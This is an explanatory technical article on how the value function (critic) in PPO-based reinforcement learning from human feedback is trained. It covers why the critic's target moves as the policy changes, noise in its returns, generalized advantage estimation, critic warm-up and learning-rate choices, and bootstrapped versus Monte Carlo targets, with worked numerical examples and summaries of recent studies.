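# Training the value function in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why its target moves and why it is noisy

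## What does the critic in RLHF predict, and what is it trained on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score finished responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI first trained language models this way with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO adds another network, the critic or value function, which reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will earn when finished. PPO then compares the actual reward with that prediction, and makes the response's tokens more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. A poor critic makes this training signal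 noisier and, in some versions of PPO, also wrong on average.

### Four networks and one round of training

According to Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, PPO has to coordinate four models, which makes it hard to train and scale. The policy, or actor, is the language model being trained, and it generates responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reference policy is a frozen copy of that model from before reinforcement learning. The reward model, also frozen, takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a single score. The critic is usually a language model too, but its output layer produces one number at every token position instead of probabilities for the next token.

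The reward model and the critic both turn text into a number, but they have different purposes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a frozen reward model keeps the objective fixed, while the critic estimates the expected reward under the current policy, so PPO has to update the critic after every batch.

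One round of PPO runs as follows.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. These responses form the rollout batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference policy computes how probable it finds each token, which yields the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The critic makes a prediction at every token, in a single pass over the text.
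3. From the rewards and the predictions, the training program computes two numbers for every token: an advantage, which will weight the policy's update, and a target, which the critic should have output.
4. Both networks take gradient steps on the batch. The program then discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

The early OpenAI systems went over each batch four times in step 4 before sampling again. Reusing responses like this is risky, because they come from a policy that has since changed, and PPO limits the damage by capping how much each token can contribute. Let ρ be the probability that the updated policy gives to a sampled token, divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximises

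min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ε is a small constant. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than the factor 1 + ε, that token stops pushing the policy any further. Tokens with a negative advantage have the mirror-image limit at 1 − ε.

### State, return, value and advantage

The state sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens generated before token t. In most reinforcement learning problems the environment adds randomness, but here the next state is the current state with the new token appended. If the reward model is fixed, all the randomness in the outcome comes from the policy's sampling.

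The return Gₜ is the sum of rewards from token t to the end of one sampled response:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In RLHF, γ is normally 1. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training is meant to improve the completion as a whole, so there is no reason to favour early rewards. The score arrives at the last token. Every earlier reward is zero apart from the KL penalty, which subtracts a little at each token.

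The value of a state is the average return from that state if the current policy π finishes the response:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The critic tries to predict this average. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, minus the value of the state in which the policy chose it, so a token with an advantage of 0.2 raises the expected return by 0.2.

Much recent work replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs a test suite on generated code. Besta and colleagues reserve the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for this case. The definitions stay the same, but if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty, the value of a state is the probability that the policy will go on to succeed. A reward model's score has no such natural scale, so the critic in RLHF has to predict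 an average on whatever scale the reward model uses.

### Why PPO subtracts a prediction

The policy update rests on the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the policy's weights θ so that the expected return goes up:

∇J = E[Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the sampled token aₜ more probable, and Ψₜ measures how well things went. Zheng and colleagues list several choices for Ψₜ, including the return, the return minus a baseline that depends only on the state, and the advantage. All of them give the same gradient on average, but the amount of noise differs greatly.

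Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with equal probability, a single parameter controls the odds, and the first token leads to a return of 11 and the second to 9. The direction term is then +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. With the raw return as Ψ, one sample gives a gradient of either 5.5 or −4.5. The average is 0.5, which is correct, but half the samples push the policy toward the worse token, and the standard deviation is 5, ten times the average. Subtracting a prediction of 10 from each return leaves 1 for the first token and −1 for the second, so every sample gives a gradient of exactly 0.5.

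The subtraction costs nothing on average because probabilities sum to one. For any state,

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

so a number that does not depend on the chosen token drops out of the expected gradient. The number need not be accurate for this to hold. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, point out that when the advantage is the observed return minus the prediction, a badly fitted critic still leaves the gradient right on average and only adds noise. It can add a lot of it. In the example above, a prediction of 30 would give gradients of −9.5 and 10.5, which is worse than having no critic.

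### From advantages to training targets

PPO usually estimates the advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), another method from Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's prediction before a token with the reward for that token plus the prediction after it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After the last token nothing remains to predict, so the program sets the next value to 0. GAE then adds up the errors from token t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

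Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. In practice the program works backwards from the end of the response, since Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁. The critic's target is the advantage plus the prediction that went into it:

Rₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

Here V_old is what the critic predicted before the round's updates began. The program holds the target constant through the gradient steps while the critic's output moves towards it. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the response tokens (the prompt does not count):

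L = mean of (V(sₜ) − Rₜ)²

When γ = λ = 1, each δ adds a prediction that the next δ subtracts, so only the rewards and the first prediction remain, and Âₜ = Gₜ − V_old(sₜ). Adding V_old(sₜ) back gives the Monte Carlo target, Rₜ = Gₜ. If the only reward comes at the end of the response, every token has that reward as its target. When λ = 0, the target is rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁), the reward for one token plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. Targets with λ below 1 are called bootstrapped because they include the critic's earlier predictions.

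Take a response of four tokens with a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. Just before each token, the critic predicted 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Token | Old prediction | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
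| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first target in the last column, 0.625, is a bootstrapped label, calculated as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 1. The reward gets only an eighth of the weight, and the critic's own predictions get the rest. The prediction dropped from 0.7 to 0.6 when the policy wrote the third token, so by the critic's estimate that token was a small mistake. With λ = 1 the token still gets an advantage of 0.3, because the response earned a reward of 1. With λ = 0.5 the critic's later predictions also affect the advantage, which shrinks to 0.1. Zheng and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a trade between bias, which is high at λ = 0, and variance, which is high at λ = 1.

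### Why squared error leads to the value

No single Monte Carlo target equals the value, except by luck. The regression can still find it, because of a property of squared error. For a fixed state s, let the critic output some number c. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(c − G)² | s] = (c − E[G | s])² + Var(G | s)

The second part does not depend on c. The first is zero exactly when c equals the conditional mean E[G | s], which is the value when the targets are Monte Carlo returns from the current policy. Suppose that from some state the policy earns a reward of 1 in seven continuations out of ten and 0 in the other three. The expected loss is then 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7, where it is still 0.21. Even a critic that predicts the value exactly would have this expected loss, so an engineer cannot judge a critic by its raw loss alone.

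Explained variance is a more useful number. It is one minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of its targets. Suppose four responses in a batch have targets 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the critic predicted 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 at one state in each. The errors are 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.1. The targets have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. A critic that always output 0.5 would get 0. One that predicted 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 would have an error variance of 0.5 and get −1, which is worse than a constant prediction.

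Explained variance doesn't detect a constant error. If every prediction in the first case were 0.3 too high, it would still be 0.6, because a constant offset doesn't change the variance of the errors. It also needs to be computed over more than one response. In the four-token example at λ = 1, all the targets are 1, so their variance is zero and the ratio is undefined. With bootstrapped targets, a high explained variance may partly reflect how closely the critic's predictions match its own earlier ones.

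### The critic in the first RLHF systems

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO with a learned preference reward to train GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, on tasks such as continuing a passage in a cheerful style. Their critic shared its network with the policy. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reimplements OpenAI's released code, describes the critic as a value head on the policy. The head's weights and bias all started at zero, so its first predictions were all 0. This was a sensible starting guess because Ziegler and colleagues had rescaled the reward model so that responses from the original language model averaged a score of 0. The head still had to learn during PPO which responses would turn out better than others.

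When the critic and the policy share a network, the critic's squared error and the policy's objective both change the same weights, and the changes from an untrained critic can be large. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the critic its own network to keep its updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, again with a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and initialised the critic with the reward model's weights. In their comparison, separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one but used more memory.

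That comparison may combine two changes, because a separate network also allows the critic to start from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues note alongside the result. If the separate critic in the comparison did start there, some of the gain could come from the better starting point. The outcome was also measured by the reward model's score, with no human judgement of the resulting summaries. Still, starting from the reward model makes sense on its face, since that network has already learned something about what people like in a summary. But Stiennon and colleagues trained it to compare whole summaries, not partial ones, and PPO needs a forecast from the critic after every token.

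*Learning to summarize from human feedback* sets γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The final score's weight in the target shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with each step back from the last token, so the targets for early tokens are far from the Monte Carlo case (λ = 1). For the first token of a summary at the task's 48-token limit, the final score makes up about 9% of the target (0.95 to the power 47), and the critic's own predictions supply nearly all the rest.

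*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3 and applied the same sequence of supervised tuning, reward model and PPO to a broad range of written instructions instead of summaries. Venkatraman and colleagues count InstructGPT and the summarisation work among the systems that paired the policy with a trained critic. In such systems, the critic was typically a copy of the language model with a scalar output.

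### Two difficulties in the regression

The critic predicts the value of a state under the current policy, so the right answer for a given state can change during training, unlike in ordinary regression, where it stays fixed. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 from some state four times in ten, and 0 otherwise. If a few rounds of training raise that to six times in ten, the correct value for the same state goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and a critic that had learned to predict 0.4 is now wrong. PPO is meant to produce this kind of improvement, so the critic's predictions go out of date faster when the policy learns well.

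The critic's labels are also noisy. The critic should predict the average return over everything the policy might write next, but each label comes from the one continuation it did write. In the four-token example, the critic predicted 0.4 at the start and the response earned 1. That response alone can't show whether 0.4 was too low or was the correct average and this response happened to score above it. The token count also overstates how much data the critic has. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, a rollout batch held 1,024 responses of 24 tokens each, which gave the critic 24,576 states to learn from but only 1,024 scores.

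## Why does the target move when the policy changes, and how can the critic keep up?

Every policy update leaves the critic partly out of date. The value of a partial response changes because a different policy will now finish it. The policy also begins to produce different partial responses, including kinds absent from the critic's training data. Meanwhile, the critic trains on returns from responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote.

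### What changes when the policy changes

Suppose the policy picks one of two tokens in some state with equal probability. The finished response earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after the first token and 0.1 after the second, and otherwise earns 0, so the value of the state is 0.5. If an update raises the probability of the first token to 0.6, the value becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, even though every finished response still earns the same reward.

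For a fixed reward and γ = 1, a general formula connects the values under an old policy π and a new policy π′:

V^π′(s) = V^π(s) + E_π′[Σₜ A^π(sₜ, aₜ) | start at s]

A token's advantage is the value after it, plus any reward, minus the value before it. When the advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return minus V^π(s). The average of this sum under the new policy is the change in value. In the example, the two tokens have advantages of +0.4 and −0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4, which gives the same 0.08. The sum has a term for every token still to come, so the value usually moves most near the start of a response. If the new policy gains 0.0001 per token over 1,000 tokens, the value of the prompt rises by 0.1, while the value ten tokens from the end rises by 0.001.

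The states that the critic evaluates also change. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards. Among its responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct before reinforcement learning and 61.8% after 1,600 gradient steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses would reasonably predict that a very long response would fail, and by the end of training that prediction would usually be wrong. More training on those responses would hardly have helped, since so few of the long ones were correct.

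In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional critic on unfamiliar problems, without changing the policy. Its mean squared error was 0.067 on mathematics problems like those in its training set and 0.131 on an easier set. On the harder AIME contest problems the error was only 0.052, probably because the policy fails at most of them, so a critic can achieve a low error by predicting values near zero. Raw error therefore does not always rise when the problems are less familiar.

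The third kind of change is staleness. After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Many systems also generate the next batch while training on the current one, which Besta and colleagues call asynchronous execution, with a limit on how old the responses may be. A Monte Carlo return is an unbiased label for the policy that produced it, so stale responses train the critic to predict the value of an old policy.

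The delays can add up. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, where test programs computed the reward. Each batch of responses was always one update old when training on it began. The critic trained on the batch before the policy did, but the advantages used the critic's predictions from before that training. At that point the critic had trained only on responses from earlier policies, so even in this carefully synchronised system, it was at least one version behind the policy whose responses it evaluated.

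### What a lagging critic does to the policy update

With λ = 1, lag alone does not push the policy in a wrong direction. Suppose the critic predicts V^π(s) − e(s), where e is how far it has fallen behind. The advantage estimate is then G − V^π(s) + e(s). Since e depends on the state and not on the token chosen there, it drops out of the expected gradient, like any other baseline error. It does make the advantages larger:

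E[(G − V^π(s) + e(s))² | s] = Var(G | s) + e(s)²

If the reward is 1 or 0 with even odds, the variance of the return is 0.25. If the critic's estimate lags the true value by 0.1, the mean squared advantage rises to 0.26, an increase of 4%, while a lag of 0.5 doubles it to 0.5. A critic can therefore lag somewhat without doing much harm.

The argument holds only if the critic's prediction does not depend on how the sampled response turned out. If the critic had already trained on that response's return, its prediction would carry information about the response's tokens, and the error would no longer cancel. It therefore makes sense that Yang and colleagues use the older predictions, despite the extra delay. The cancellation is also exact only for the first gradient step on fresh responses. Once the policy has changed, PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a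 shift in the advantages can change which tokens still influence the update.

With λ below 1, lag can bias the gradient even on the first step. Suppose the critic is too low by the same amount e everywhere. Within the response, each temporal-difference error subtracts one prediction from the next, so e cancels. After the last token the next value is 0, so the final error is too high by e. GAE adds this excess to earlier tokens' advantages, weighted by λⁿ for a token n places before the last. At λ = 0.95, a token ten places back receives 0.60e and one forty places back only 0.13e. Tokens that lead to an early ending therefore get a larger bonus, which would push the policy toward short responses regardless of quality. A real critic lags by different amounts in different states, which makes the bias harder to predict.

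### How fast should the critic follow?

A critic that follows quickly also follows the noise. A small calculation shows the trade, as an illustration only: it treats one state in isolation and supplies a new return from it at every update, whereas a real critic meets most states once and has to generalise between similar ones. Let the critic move its prediction v a fraction α of the way to each new return:

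v ← v + α(G − v)

Let the true value rise by d per update, and let the returns scatter around it with variance σ². Each update closes a fraction α of the average gap between value and prediction, and the rise in the value then reopens it by d. The gap stops changing when

lag = (1 − α) × lag + d, which gives lag = d/α

Each update multiplies the variance of the prediction's noise by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ² from the new return, so the variance also settles, at ασ²/(2 − α).

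We set σ² = 0.25, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward when passing and failing are equally likely, and d = 0.005, which would move a value from 0.25 to 0.75 in 100 updates. The last column uses the formula for the mean squared advantage at λ = 1.

| α | Lag | Standard deviation of the noise | Total error (root mean square) | Rise in mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 26% |
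| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 11% |

Most of the slowest critic's error comes from lag, while most of the fastest critic's comes from noise. The total error is lowest near α = 0.07, and for small α the best setting is roughly (4d²/σ²)^(1/3). So if the policy improves eight times as fast, the critic should move about four times as far toward each return. This is a reason to choose the critic's learning rate in relation to the policy's.

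Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies d and σ by ten, so the best α stays the same. The trade-off should therefore hold for a reward model's scores as well as for pass-or-fail rewards, although the numbers may differ. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near its starting point, which may make values change more slowly and favour a slower critic. The experiments below don't test this, because they all use rewards computed by a program.

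Stale responses add to the lag. If the returns are k updates old, the critic follows a value that is k updates old, and the lag becomes d/α + kd. In the illustration, Yang and colleagues' delay of one update adds 0.005. A delay of twenty updates would add 0.1, as much as the original lag at α = 0.05.

### Training the critic before the policy moves

The same rule describes a critic at the start of training. With α = 0.05, the critic needs about 45 updates to remove 90% of the error in its first prediction, and the policy trains on poor advantages in the meantime. Critic warm-up means training the critic first, usually with the policy frozen. While the policy is frozen, its value doesn't change, so d is zero and the critic can average over many returns without falling behind.

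Yang and colleagues report that in a run without warm-up, their critic's explained variance started at −33.6, meaning its errors had 34.6 times the variance of the returns it was supposed to predict. Explained variance stayed below zero for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In the main run, which started from a warmed-up critic, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Both the critic's targets and the policy's advantages used λ = 1, so the high values don't come from the critic matching its own earlier predictions.

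The runs differed in more than warm-up. The cold critic predicted whether the agent had passed a task, while the warm critic predicted how many checks the agent had passed, on a fixed scale, for tasks from a different collection. The runs also used different starting weights and differed in a technique for keeping training consistent with generation. The warm critic's reward may be easier to predict. Half of its tasks have four checks or fewer and some have about 35, so a critic could explain part of the variance by guessing from the instructions how many checks a task has. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from warm-up, although the comparison does show how bad a cold critic can be.

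The engineers warmed up the critic by training it alongside the policy for one pass over the first collection, then kept only the critic. That collection supports only pass-or-fail rewards, but two batches were enough to recalibrate the critic before the main run, which used a graded reward. The critic had apparently learned something about which terminal sessions go well that was still useful under the new reward.

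*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using agents trained on two small puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. One experiment compared ordinary PPO with a version that first trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Another trained both networks from the beginning, but for the first 50 steps in Sokoban and 25 in FrozenLake it subtracted the batch's average return instead of the critic's predictions. Each change improved on ordinary PPO. The second experiment is more informative because it needed no additional responses, and removing the untrained critic from the advantages was enough to help. But all the runs shared a single random seed, so they can't show how reliable the gain is, and both games are far from open-ended writing.

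Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found no benefit from warm-up when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. This setup favoured starting without warm-up. Each of the 1,500 rounds used 1,024 responses, so the critic trained on about a thousand responses per problem on average, and a poor start took up little of the run. In their larger experiments, one of which used about 40,000 problems, they still gave the critic 15 warm-up rounds but did not report a comparison without them. The finding is good evidence that warm-up is sometimes unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about long responses to prompts that the critic rarely sees twice.

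SAO, a method for training agents with one response per prompt and asynchronous generation, is at the other extreme. *Li2SAO* (2026), a later attempt to improve the method, reports that SAO's developers found the cold critic to be a major bottleneck and large-scale pretraining to be essential. A bad critic would plausibly do more damage in this setting because there are no other responses to the same prompt to supply a baseline.

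### Which responses should the critic learn from first?

Warming up the critic on the current policy's responses gives it the right values for that policy but doesn't prepare it for what the policy will write later. VC-PPO, an earlier method, pretrains the critic only on the initial policy's responses. Shen and colleagues instead pretrained a critic on responses pooled from policies of different strengths, including stronger ones that had produced long correct answers. They then started two training runs from the same 35-billion-parameter policy, one with this critic and one with a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses.

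The critic pretrained on broader data had higher explained variance and lower error early in training. The gap narrowed as the other critic learned from new responses. At 1,600 gradient steps, the average score over seven benchmarks was 80.78 with broad pretraining and 79.86 without it. Some or all of this difference could come from having nearly ten times as much text, since the broad collection held 327,680 responses and 7.08 billion tokens, compared with 65,536 responses and 0.74 billion tokens in the narrower one. The runs were also not repeated systematically with other seeds, and a gap of less than one point may not hold up across seeds.

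Training the critic on responses from a mix of policies can, in principle, make its predictions less accurate. If a weak policy solves a problem 20% of the time and a strong one 60%, equal numbers of responses from each teach the critic to predict 40% at the prompt, which is wrong for both. Later in a response, the critic may be able to adjust its prediction because the text can indicate which kind of policy wrote it. The prompt doesn't indicate this, so the critic still needs returns from the current policy to correct its first predictions.

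Shen and colleagues also looked at why the first updates go badly. A critic's value head is a short list of weights w that turns the network's last hidden vector h into a prediction. If the prediction misses by an error ε, the squared-error gradient is εh for the head and εw for the hidden vector. Because h is large and the new weights w are small, the head receives a much larger gradient than the layers below it. In the first ten updates, the head's 2,048 parameters accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm. If the training program then shrinks the whole gradient to a maximum length, the head's gradient still makes up almost all of that length, and the rest of the network hardly changes.

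In one experiment, starting the critic's head with smaller weights lowered its loss early in training. The rewards were −1 and +1, and the loss was half the squared error, so a critic that always output 0 would have a loss of 0.5. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the loss averaged 0.72 over the first 20 updates, worse than always outputting 0. With a standard deviation of 1/(hidden size + 1), about 0.0005, it averaged 0.45. The difference mostly faded with training. Over the last 20 updates, the loss averaged 0.24 with the larger scale and 0.21 with the smaller one. Starting the weights at exactly zero, as OpenAI's first RLHF code did, worked nearly as well as the smaller scale, with a loss of 0.47 at the start and 0.22 at the end.

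The limit on gradient length mattered less than expected from the theory. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the share of shortened updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 either way, possibly because the optimiser already rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so uniformly smaller gradients need not produce smaller steps. This should carry over to RLHF, since the gradient formulas do not depend on where the reward comes from. However, a head that starts near zero needs reward scores centred near zero, as Ziegler and colleagues arranged.

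### Faster learning and extra passes

Once both networks are training, an engineer can make the critic follow its target faster by raising its learning rate or by going over each batch more often. Either change has much the same effect as a larger α. For example, two passes over the same return move the prediction 1 − (1 − α)² of the way to that return. For α = 0.05 this is 0.0975, almost twice as far as one pass. The second pass adds no new information about the value, so it reduces lag but increases noise.

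Several recent systems run the critic faster than the policy, but by different factors. Shen and colleagues set its learning rate at five times the policy's and use two passes over each batch for the critic against one for the policy. Qi and colleagues use a factor of ten. Yang and colleagues use 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the policy, a factor of 15. (They also describe the critic's rate as 30 times the actor's, which appears to compare it with a base rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate the actor used.)

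Yang and colleagues compared several ratios on a smaller model with 27 billion parameters. Going from 10 to 20 raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the critic's warm-up further. With faster learning, explained variance also first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50. The reward stayed flat throughout. They concluded that the critic had learned to predict the returns better, but that the returns gave the policy too little to learn from because the agent failed most of the hard tasks completely. These runs show that a large improvement in the critic can leave the policy's reward unchanged. They don't show that an accurate critic would have been useless, since an explained variance of 0.11 is still poor.

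In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO), Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their usual two critic updates per batch with one. They concluded that a single update could not keep up with rapid changes in the policy and gave a less reliable baseline. The calculation above suggests that asynchronous training would have this problem, since the returns are already old when they arrive.

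They also froze the critic's attention layers, which determine how much each position draws on the tokens before it, and trained the remaining layers. In their comparison, this regularised the critic better than training every parameter did. Freezing complements the extra update because a second pass makes the critic react more strongly to each noisy return, while frozen layers limit how it can react. Too much freezing would presumably leave the critic unable to follow the moving target, and the best balance may depend on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues freeze attention during pretraining too, along with the component that routes tokens between the model's specialised subnetworks.

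### Telling the critic which policy it is judging

A conventional critic stores all its information about the current policy in its weights, so each time the policy changes, it needs gradient steps to replace outdated information. Shan and colleagues tried giving the critic some of this information as text, which they call in-context conditioning. Their critic, part of a method called GenAC, is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success, which is divided by 10 to get a value. Its prompt contains the policy's size, a running average of the policy's recent rewards, and an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution.

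The running average follows the same update rule as the critic in the illustration, but it is much easier to learn because all 1,024 responses in each training step contribute to one number. If every response moved the average by a thousandth of the distance (an assumed figure), the average would cover 64% of any change within a single step, and noise would contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.01. A general improvement in the policy could therefore reach the critic quickly through the average, but improvements on particular kinds of problem would still have to reach it through the text or the weights.

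To measure accuracy, Shan and colleagues took 14,190 partial solutions by an 8-billion-parameter policy, had the policy finish each one 16 times, and used the average reward as the true value. After full training, the critic had a mean squared error of 0.051 with the extra information and 0.058 without it. GPT-5, with no special training, had errors of 0.129 with the information and 0.164 without it. So a much stronger model was a worse critic than a small one that had trained on this policy's outcomes. The critic has to predict how often this particular policy will reach the right answer from a partial solution, as well as judge whether the solution is sound.

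However, these measurements used one fixed policy. They show that the information helps the critic predict for that policy, but not whether it helps the critic follow a changing one. Testing that would require comparing the critic's error late in training with and without the running average. In a full run, the method reached an average of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO averaged over three runs. Each step took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO. The gain reflects the whole design, including the written reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of in-context conditioning alone.

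An RLHF version could put the average reward-model score in the prompt. Those scores have no natural scale, so the critic would have to learn from returns what they mean before the average became useful.

### Can a critic lose the ability to follow?

All these remedies assume that the critic can still learn from new returns. Neural networks sometimes become worse at fitting new targets after long training on moving ones, an effect called loss of plasticity. More gradient steps can fix ordinary lag, but they may not fix loss of plasticity. Resetting some of the weights or training a new network can work better.

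A related effect appears even when the target moves only temporarily. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers on data that changed during an early phase and then on ordinary, fixed data. The classifiers fitted the training images almost as well as usual but did worse on new ones. A critic with this problem could fit the batch it had just trained on well and still predict badly for the next.

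*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) studied PPO agents in Atari games and simulated robot control. The agents' internal representations came to use fewer independent directions, and their networks lost some of their capacity to fit new targets. Stronger non-stationarity made this worse, and the policy could eventually collapse regardless of how well the critic performed. The study used small networks trained from scratch and focused on the policy, so it only suggests that language-model critics might have similar problems.

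None of the language-model studies described above tests for plasticity loss in the critic. Shan and colleagues found that VC-PPO's early lead over methods without a critic shrank during training, as one would expect if its critic were losing the ability to learn. They attribute this to the limits of predicting a value in a single pass through the network, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Some of Shen and colleagues' results are evidence against plasticity loss. The critic with narrow pretraining kept catching up during training, and in a run with one response per prompt, explained variance was still 0.67 near the end of 1,600 policy updates.

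Those 1,600 updates came from only 200 rollout batches, while game-playing agents often go through thousands, so language-model critics may not have trained long enough for the problem to appear. One could test this directly by training a critic from late in a run and a copy saved at the start on the same new responses, with the same settings, and comparing their errors on responses that neither had seen. If the later critic had the larger error despite its extra training, plasticity loss would be a likely cause.

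## Should the critic learn from final rewards or from its own predictions?

With λ below 1, the critic's target includes the critic's own predictions, so it moves when the critic changes as well as when the policy does. In the four-token example, the first token's target at λ = 0.5 was 0.625, with seven eighths of the weight on the critic's predictions for the three later states. If an update raises each of those predictions by 0.1, the target rises to 0.7125 even though the policy, response and reward have not changed, while the Monte Carlo target (λ = 1) stays at 1.

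### How the critic's errors get into its target

Suppose that γ = 1, that the only reward r comes at the end, and that n more tokens follow token t. The target is then a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the reward:

Rₜ = (1 − λ)[V_old(sₜ₊₁) + λV_old(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V_old(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿr

The weights add up to 1, and the reward's weight, λⁿ, shrinks with distance from the reward. It is about 0.006 for the first of 100 tokens with λ = 0.95, and about 0.00004 for the first of 1,000 tokens with λ = 0.99. The rest of the weight is on the critic's predictions, so nearly all of their error carries over into the target. If every prediction is 0.1 too high, the target for the first of the 100 tokens is 0.0994 too high, so fitting it perfectly corrects almost none of the error.

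When the critic learns partly from its own predictions, its errors are corrected first at the end of the response, where the reward dominates the target. In later rounds, the corrected predictions improve the targets of earlier tokens. If the critic fitted every target exactly, a correction would move back by 1/(1 − λ) tokens per round on average, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. Halving the error at the first of 1,000 tokens would take about 50 rounds, and by then the policy would have changed too. A real critic generalises between positions and may need fewer rounds. A Monte Carlo target avoids this delay because it gives every token the final reward directly.

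Bootstrapping is also harder to analyse. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a semi-gradient method, meaning that each update treats the target as a constant even though the target depends on the network being updated. Such methods tend to be unstable, whereas fitting observed rewards is ordinary regression. The theorem in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers only stored Monte Carlo targets. Extending it to bootstrapped targets would require a further bound on the error in the target.

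### What bootstrapping offers in return

A bootstrapped target is less noisy than the final reward. Suppose the critic is perfect, a response of 1,000 tokens is equally likely to earn a reward of 1 or 0, and each token removes an equal share of the uncertainty about that reward. The temporal-difference errors are then uncorrelated, so the target's variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by λ²ˡ for an error l tokens ahead. At λ = 1, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At λ = 0.95, the variance is about 0.0026 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, roughly the same as for the average reward of 100 complete responses.

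A perfect critic would give steady bootstrapped targets, but it would have nothing left to learn. An inaccurate critic's targets can be just as steady and still be wrong.

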